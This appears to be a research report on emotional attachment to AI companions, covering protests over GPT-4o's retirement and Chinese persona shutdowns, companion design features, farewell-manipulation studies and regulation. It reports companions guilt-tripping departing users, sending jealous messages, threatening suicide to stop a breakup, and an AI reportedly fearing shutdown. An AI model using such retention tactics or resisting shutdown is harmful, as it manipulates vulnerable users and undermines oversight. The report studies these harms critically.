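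*China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Chinese users protested by uninstalling the apps and urging one another to phone the companies. They also boycotted the official migration route, gave its replacement app bad reviews and filed nearly a thousand complaints on consumer websites. One man ordered 500 grams of fresh cow dung for delivery to the platform's founder.

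姜 also mentions users suing the platforms, but names no case and notes that unverified claims about lawsuits were circulating among the protesters. Users do not seem to have won any ruling. By mid-August the platforms had not replied publicly, and Doubao's date for deleting the data still stood in mid-October.

A thousand complaints is very few for services of this size. Many people probably thought complaining was useless, as did the restaurant owner who told 姜 that you can't take on a platform or a tech giant. The owner had told nobody about her AI partner, so shame may also have kept her quiet. The removals relieved some parents, who had worried about how much their small children used AI companions.

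Some protesters proposed alternatives to withdrawing the feature. Users quoted in Yicai's news report of 4 July 2026 suggested charging for it or, if the worry was about children, checking people's identities. Adults who are deeply attached to an AI can still accept safeguards that let them keep it.

Users can stay attached to an AI even after they recognize that it is harming them. One woman modelled her AI persona on an ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Sixth Tone describes her chatting as an addiction that made her cling to the past. When Doubao closed the feature, she still joined a rights-protection group, and she said she would "be very willing to pay" if it reopened.

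### Few of these users called the AI family

Spouses are the main exception. ChinaTechNews' *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026) describes a woman from Tianjin who wrote a memorial post for her "AI husband" of two years, though she acknowledged that he "isn't real". In one #keep4o post, a user thanked OpenAI for bringing the model back and wrote, "We are a family."

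Users also compared whoever took the AI away to a parent. A #keep4o poster likened OpenAI to "a tyrant parent" who snatches a child's plate. Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend in China, said it was as if "we were forced to be separated by our parents". In both comparisons, the user is a child objecting to someone else's authority. Neither treats the AI as a parent or a child, so they aren't evidence that kinship framing drove the protests.

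### Attachment or loss of choice?

People interpret the GPT-4o episode in two ways. One is that attached users kept a model in service that its own maker thought too flattering. The other is that paying customers objected when a company took away a product without warning, as they might have with any software they relied on.

OpenAI's conduct gives some support to the first reading. It had already rolled back one version of GPT-4o because it flattered users, and it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff posted that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and that he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post, which was not a statement of company policy.

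The second reading explains why people who used the model for work were angry too. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their existing work and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

Wu found 11,613 posts that asked OpenAI to restore or keep access to the model. Of these, 24.7% appealed to trust or the relationship and the same share appealed to users' rights, so the posts don't support one reading over the other.

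What people write is also a poor guide to why they are upset. Many of the Chinese protesters publicly denied any emotional dependence and said they were defending their "digital intellectual property". According to 姜, they did this to win support from outsiders. Some of the people who made rights claims under #keep4o could have been equally attached but expected ridicule. Conversely, a customer who mainly wants a refund might express grief to get more attention.

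The February protest was larger than the August one, even though users had two weeks' notice of the second withdrawal. This is evidence that the lack of warning in August was not the whole explanation. Loss of choice could still explain both protests, because users lost the option again in February, this time permanently. By then the movement also had slogans, petitions and experienced campaigners, which may have made the protest larger.

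Attachment to the old model and annoyance at losing a choice probably both mattered. The sudden removal gave both groups of users a reason to complain in August, but attachment probably did more to keep people posting for months. OpenAI could have learned more about these motives by offering several newer models when it withdrew the old one. That would probably have largely satisfied customers who mainly wanted a choice, but not people who missed one particular persona.

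### Had the new models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, five with an intermediate model and five with GPT-5-mini, a small model from the newer generation. An automated system scored every reply from 1 to 10.

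| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was small enough to be chance, but the other two differences were not. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting that someone was in danger but more likely to give advice best left to professionals. The largest gap came in a conversation with a minor who was self-harming. GPT-4o scored 3.6 for detecting the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

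Keeman and Keeman's results don't fully support their conclusion that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They tested GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's developer interface, not the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and they scored the replies with their own product. Two replies with the same empathy score can also sound quite different to someone who has talked to one of the models every night for a year.

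The study did not measure flattery, so it can't show whether OpenAI was right to consider GPT-4o too agreeable. It does suggest that keeping the old model had drawbacks for some vulnerable users and perhaps benefits for others.

### Did protest delay a safety measure?

| Withdrawal | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | Returned to earlier customers in March 2023 |
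| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Little or none | Restored within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | Not reversed |
| Doubao's personas, July 2026 | 12 days | Not reversed; records available until 15 October |
| Qwen's user-built personas, July 2026 | About a week | Not reversed |

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT 190 days after it stopped being the default. The model was available for nearly all of that time because OpenAI had reversed its earlier decision to remove it. The company presented the August change as a move to a better product. If it also wanted to get rid of a model that encouraged unhealthy reliance, the protest delayed a safety measure by about six months, but if it mainly wanted to simplify its product, the protest delayed a commercial decision.

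OpenAI's switching of sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to other models is a clearer case of users opposing a safety measure. It let the company keep GPT-4o available while removing it from some of the riskiest conversations. Wu counted 5,746 posts, or 21% of all posts with a specific demand, that called on OpenAI to stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, including this switching. Some of these people were attached to GPT-4o, but others complained that the service had become rigid or less capable.

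Replika is the best example of users reversing a restriction that began with a safety concern, though they reversed only part of it. In China, protests caused no delay. The companies there faced a legal deadline, which gave them a strong reason to ignore the complaints, whereas OpenAI was free to reverse its decision. That the deadline made the difference is only a plausible guess, because there are so few cases and they differ in so many ways.

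Even an on-time withdrawal may not protect the users it is meant to help. Just Security notes that smaller Chinese companion apps kept running after the largest platforms had closed their personas. The most attached users have the strongest reason to switch to these apps, and could end up with a less careful provider.

Providers may also avoid changes because they expect a backlash. 爱范儿 argues that users' relationships with an AI help a company keep its customers but take away its freedom to change its product. Outsiders would never see most of these decisions, so a count of public reversals could understate how much influence attached users have.

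### What providers changed afterwards

The most visible change the second time was that OpenAI gave two weeks' notice. That was enough time to save conversations and say goodbye, but not much for someone who had built a business around the model. Four days after the retirement, developers lost access to the version closest to the one in ChatGPT. They could still use a fixed version from November 2024, so a determined user could reach a version of GPT-4o, though not the one she had been talking to.

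Anthropic took a different approach in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. One of its stated reasons was that retiring a model is a loss for users who value it.

A company can preserve a model without keeping it available. The woman whose partner Theodore is a version of Claude would still be unable to talk to him if Anthropic withdrew the model, but the company could in principle bring it back. Among #keep4o posts that made a specific demand, only 3.5% called for long-term preservation or independent use, while 42% called for access to be restored or maintained.

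Researchers have proposed ways to make the withdrawal easier for users. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways of carrying parts of a relationship over to a new model. Naito recommends briefly running the old and new models side by side. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these measures reduces grief or protest.

A long overlap would also be a bad idea if a model were dangerous, since it would prolong the harm and give opponents of the withdrawal time to organise. Doubao avoided that problem by stopping new conversations on 15 July but letting people read and save the old ones for another three months. This should help users who fear losing a shared history, but not those who miss the conversation itself.

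Some future withdrawals will happen because the provider goes out of business, leaving users with no one to ask to bring the AI back. In October 2026 Character.AI, an American company whose roughly 12 million monthly users talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy protection. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. If it closes, users will be able to download their data, but the company has not promised that their characters can move to another service.

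## Which product features and rules encourage or limit family-like bonds?

Companion apps build bonds by giving the AI a role in the user's life, remembering what the user says, making the AI seem to need the user, and having it object when the user leaves. Laws and company rules limit some of these features, mostly for children. A few rules make it easier for adults to stop an AI or complain about it, but nobody seems to have tested whether any rule changes how attached users behave.

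Most research on these features covers people with AI boyfriends or girlfriends, or people who had just started using a chatbot, but Chinese regulators have written a rule specifically about AI relatives.

### How products build a bond

Some products supply the family role themselves, such as Replika with its "brother" setting and Hyodol with its "grandchild". But the ALEX-3 experiment suggests that a label works only when people find it believable. If so, whatever keeps "brother" believable after six months may matter more than the label itself.

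In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied such features in romantic relationships with AI. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had started a relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats in a diary. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

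Memory did much to strengthen users' bonds with their companions. One woman felt that her companion cared about her because he brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. Another said that as her Replika learned more about her, "she became more than a tool". But an agent that forgets its user's corrections will repeat its mistakes, so removing memory might weaken the bond but would also make the system harder to correct.

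Many companions also claimed to need the user. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she really did. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. The student immediately asked what was worrying it.

Some AI companions sent messages unprompted. While one woman was visiting her human boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with a person and "not me right now". She had already started calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend" to placate the AI. Another woman suspected that her companion's messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat. She still felt a sense of obligation to him, as she felt he might only be "alive" while she was talking to him.

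At least one app made money when a user tried to repair the relationship. When a woman argued with her AI boyfriend, it would block her and she had to win it back. The arguments used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

Two of the women tried to correct their AI companions, which kept turning conversations towards sex. One told hers, "Stop. Don't do that. Shut up." It apologised and then did it again. Both women were willing to object, but the product did not respond properly.

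Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence shows what the companions wrote and how users felt, but not why the companies built them that way. Participants also chose which excerpts to share, and the study had no comparison group. Knox and colleagues suggest several possible causes of needy behaviour, including training that rewards engagement, training on human writing that often depicts jealous lovers, and users choosing possessive characters because they like them.

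The case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, shows how far a person may go to protect an AI. His conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA reportedly included its fears of being turned off. According to Knox and colleagues, he sought a lawyer for it and disclosed confidential information, and Google dismissed him. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that he had called LaMDA "a sweet kid" in a message asking colleagues to take care of it. That comes close to describing it as family, but he also believed it was a person, and that belief alone may have been enough to make him protect it.

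### What happens when the user says goodbye

The most extreme message in Chen and Hiniker's study came from a Character.AI companion. Another user had based him on a book character with a mental illness, but the woman who chose him hadn't read the book. He called her an idiot and told her what not to wear. When she wanted to break up, he wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The threat frightened her and put her off AI relationships, but the relationship did end. The threat may have come from the character rather than from a company's plan to keep her using the app.

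In one study, a Replika user had decided to delete the app after an exam, but her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". The relationship eventually ended, but when she logged back in years later to look for excerpts for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. Another participant wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but couldn't stick to his decision because his companions waved and moved their mouths when they talked.

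*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often companion apps try to keep users from leaving. A language model played the user on six apps and said goodbye after four exchanges. Two researchers then judged whether the app's reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye. The sample was 200 replies from each app.

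PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, gave none. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the share to 31% (374 of 1,200). The conversations were very short, so the apps evidently use these replies on new users as well as established ones. The apps may have changed since this audit.

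In an experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent it a farewell message. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate study of 1,137 people, who read either one of the manipulative replies or a neutral one and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

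| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Time before leaving | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't given it an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
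| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer. De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement rose by up to 14 times, a figure that is so large mainly because hardly anyone wrote anything after a polite goodbye. Even the most effective reply kept people talking for only about a minute and a half.

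That reply worked by making people curious, and it did not make them more inclined to quit the app, so a company that tracked only usage and complaints would have little reason to remove it. The claim of need was the least effective of the five and made many people want to leave for good. One participant answered it with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later. The more aggressive replies made people angry, and anger led them to write more but not to stay longer, perhaps because they were telling the chatbot off.

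Guilt explained none of the extra engagement, and De Freitas and colleagues had not expected it to after one brief chat. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, but both are very short compared with a two-year relationship. Someone who thinks of Jessie as a daughter might find "I need you" much harder to ignore, but nobody seems to have tested this.

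### Relationships with no natural ending

An AI companion can be hard to leave even if it never objects when the user says goodbye. Human relationships end when people die, move away or fall out, but Knox and colleagues point out that an AI companion can continue for as long as someone runs it. The user therefore has to decide to end the relationship, and may feel guilty about it.

One suggestion is to give companions endings of their own. A companion could become more independent over time, rest for longer periods or reach the end of its story. The Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet from the 1990s, shows that the type of ending matters. Children were upset when neglected Tamagotchis died, but some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left.

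This kind of ending would suit an AI that someone thinks of as a child, because parents expect children to leave home. If a "daughter" moved out, the user wouldn't have to delete her. However, Knox and colleagues acknowledge that users might object vehemently to a companion programmed to die. Some might also object to one programmed to move out. A planned departure also doesn't help if a system has to be stopped today. If the AI is an agent, the provider would also need to make sure that it no longer had access to the user's bank account after it left.

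One proposal is for AI companions to reassure users that being offline doesn't distress the companion. Another is for companions to avoid expressing fear or suffering at all. The second proposal might weaken the bond and make it easier for users to stop, but it would do less for those who fear losing a shared history. Apparently, none of these proposals has been tested on users.

### China's rules on virtual relatives

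China's measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, the day Doubao closed its custom personas. The final version almost reversed the draft's rules on AI relatives. The table compares the draft published in December 2025 with City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the final measures.

| | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed if a guardian agrees | No virtual relatives or partners. Under-14s need a guardian's consent for other humanlike services |
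| Older people | No services that simulate their relatives or certain other people close to them | No such ban. Providers must give guidance, warn of risks and respond to requests for help |
| Each two hours of continuous use | A reminder to pause (required once use exceeds two hours) | A reminder to keep an eye on the time |

The published measures dropped the ban on simulating older people's relatives. A company may offer an older person an AI grandson, but may not offer a teenager an AI big brother. The measures don't explain the change, but they encourage companies to expand companionship services for older people, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) also reports.

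The ban for minors bars companies from offering them AI in a family role, but doesn't by itself help a child correct or stop an AI that is still available. It may also be easy to get around, as Just Security reports that minors can register with an adult's identity or phone number. On ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang, the minor mode leaves only four personas, all teachers or homework helpers, but ByteDance states in its privacy policy only that it "may" verify a user's age.

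China's measures prohibit "excessively catering to users" of any age in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction. The scope of the ban is somewhat unclear because Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists inducing dependence "and" damaging the user's real relationships, while Just Security uses "or". If a regulator has to show both, an app that makes users dependent without harming their other relationships might escape the ban.

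This rule mainly targets attachment, but it could also help users correct an AI, because they have a better chance of noticing a companion's mistakes when it flatters them less. However, a company could comply by making its AI colder without making it more accurate.

The rule on leaving is more directly useful. Providers must offer a convenient way to exit and stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave through a button, voice command or keyword. They may not obstruct the user's exit by continuing the interaction. A reply such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" would seem to break that rule, but it's less clear whether an ordinary "I'm heading off now" counts as a request to leave. If it doesn't, companies could keep the manipulative farewells and still comply by providing a working exit button.

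Users must also be able to copy and delete their chat history. The draft mentioned only deletion, so the final version may be more helpful to people who hesitate to delete a companion because they fear losing their shared past.

Providers must set up an easy way to complain, publish deadlines and report back on what they did. This could help users who think reporting is pointless, but it doesn't protect users from embarrassment or from the risk that the company will respond by changing a persona they love.

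The measures exempt work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. An AI agent that pays bills would probably be exempt, even if its owner called it "my son". It might be covered if it also offered regular emotional support. Just Security notes that general-purpose tools can become companions, and that the measures provide no clear way to classify them.

The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins, which is small for a large company. It applies to violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which would usually be a far more serious threat. Dong and Wang (2026), two Chinese legal scholars, criticise the measures in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of humanlike AI interaction services") for vague definitions and too narrow a test of who is vulnerable. They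 want regulators to consider a user's mental condition too.

### American laws cover less

US states have mostly focused on suicide, sexual content and making sure users know they are talking to a machine. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedding values and procedural defence"), Xin Yanyan (2026) compares China's draft with the New York and California laws. Xin argues that the American approach leaves intimacy with an AI up to the user, except in extreme cases. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the product.

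| Law | Main requirements | Help with stopping or correcting an AI |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Disclosure if a reasonable person could be misled; a suicide protocol; for known minors, a break reminder at least every three hours | A prompt for minors to pause |
| New York, S3008C | Detection of suicidal thoughts; referral to crisis services; reminders that the companion is a computer | Little direct help |
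| Oregon, SB 1546, and Washington, HB 2225 (both from 1 January 2027) | Protection against suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation; for minors, limits on reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment | Less pressure on minors to stay |

The details for New York, Oregon and Washington come from Just Security. The Oregon and Washington laws come closest to addressing the tactics De Freitas and colleagues studied, which apps use when users try to leave, but they restrict these tactics only for minors.

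An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have gone further than the one the California Legislature enacted. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging users to engage more. It would also have required reminders for all users at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. The enacted version requires the three-hour reminder only when the operator knows the user is a minor. The reminder must tell the user to take a break and, according to the committee's summary of the enacted duties, repeat that the chatbot isn't human.

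Operators in California must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, these reports include how many times operators referred users to crisis services. These counts could reveal something about dangerous conversations, but not whether attached users complain less about an AI's misconduct.

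### What companies ask of their own models

In October 2025 OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models. ChatGPT has a separate mode for users it identifies as likely to be under 18, which Just Security says should reduce their exposure to romantic role-play. These measures are meant to weaken unhealthy bonds. They could help someone stop using ChatGPT, but a user who relies less on a chatbot emotionally can still accept its mistakes.

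In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in the user's real interest, and to care whether people who come to it for emotional support have other support too. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. This last rule matters more when an agent has to be stopped, though much of it concerns oversight by Anthropic and other responsible organisations rather than a user's reluctance to delete a companion.

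Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 requires its models to accept shutdown. THE Journal reported that the company had not yet used the draft in training. A model that follows such a rule won't resist being switched off, and ideally it won't plead as the robots in the laboratory experiments did. But a user who is afraid of hurting the model may still not switch it off. A calm reply could even make the decision harder for someone who sees the model as a child being brave.

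Companies can write these rules without giving users any new controls. To support user oversight, they would also need to provide a visible stop button, a record of what an agent has done and a way to make corrections last. If corrections don't last, a model might politely accept one and repeat the mistake the next day, much as the companion did after apologising for its sexual remarks.

### Do disclosures and reminders work?

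Telling people that they are talking to an AI can correct a false belief, but most companion users already know. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but he still felt that she existed. When she said she wished she could cook for him, he was "deeply, deeply moved". The participants who politely reassured Jessie also knew that it was an AI.

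In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) tested whether believing a partner is a chatbot changes the effects of confiding in it. Ninety-eight people each confided in a person, whom some believed to be a chatbot. Talking about their feelings helped both groups about equally. Each participant had only one conversation with a stranger, so the study doesn't show whether a label weakens an existing bond. But it suggests that telling people they're talking to a machine won't by itself stop them from finding comfort in it.

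Disclosure can also reduce the comfort people get from an AI. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones did, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from an AI. A law requiring constant labels might therefore make some lonely users feel worse without making them more likely to correct the AI.

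Neither experiment tested the reminders that China and California require. There seems to be no published trial showing whether a message after two or three hours makes attached users stop or whether they dismiss it. China also lets providers deliver the reminder in the conversation instead of in a pop-up, so a companion could deliver it in the same affectionate voice that had kept the user there for two hours.

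A useful trial would randomly give users of AI companions no reminder, a reminder of the time, a reminder that the companion is an AI, or a button that ends the session without a reply from the companion. Researchers would record whether people stopped, how soon they came back and how lonely they felt that evening. They should also plant a few errors in the companion's answers to see whether users question them, because a reminder that gets people to take a break may not make them more critical.

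### Do these limits take away comfort people want?

The main objection to all these limits is that many users want the bond. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study thought $40 was worth paying for a companion that seemed to understand what it was like to be autistic in his family. A woman travelling alone sent her companion a photo, and it recommended a nearby restaurant, claiming to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew the trip was made up, but she no longer felt lonely.

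Knox and colleagues cite a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. They also cite a four-week experiment in which people who used chatbots more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the second result doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. But it means that a user's enjoyment is not enough to show that a companion is good for them.

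Part of the disagreement is about which of a user's wishes a company should serve. Knox and colleagues compare serving the immediate wish to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. A user may likewise want another hour with a companion but also wish they spent less time with it. Just Security points out that "One person's harmless comfort is another's dependency", and a rule written for users who want to cut back could be unfair to those who don't.

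Some limits take much less away from users than others. In the second farewell experiment, people who got the hint stayed longer than those who got a polite goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy the extra conversation more, with average ratings all between 56 and 58 out of 100. Banning such hints for adults would probably take away little they value, and would make it easier to leave.

A ban on family roles could be a serious loss for some people. The draft's ban on simulating older people's relatives might have ruled out a Chinese version of the Hyodol "grandchild" doll. In the study of Korean immigrants, many of those who kept the doll rarely heard from their own children.

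An AI companion's claim to need its user may be the hardest feature to regulate, because some people find comfort in being needed. Knox and colleagues would allow an AI pet to invite care if the benefits clearly outweighed the harm. Such a pet could ask for attention during the day and still let its owner switch it off without protest. A companion that said it was just as happy alone would be easier to leave, but some owners might no longer want it.
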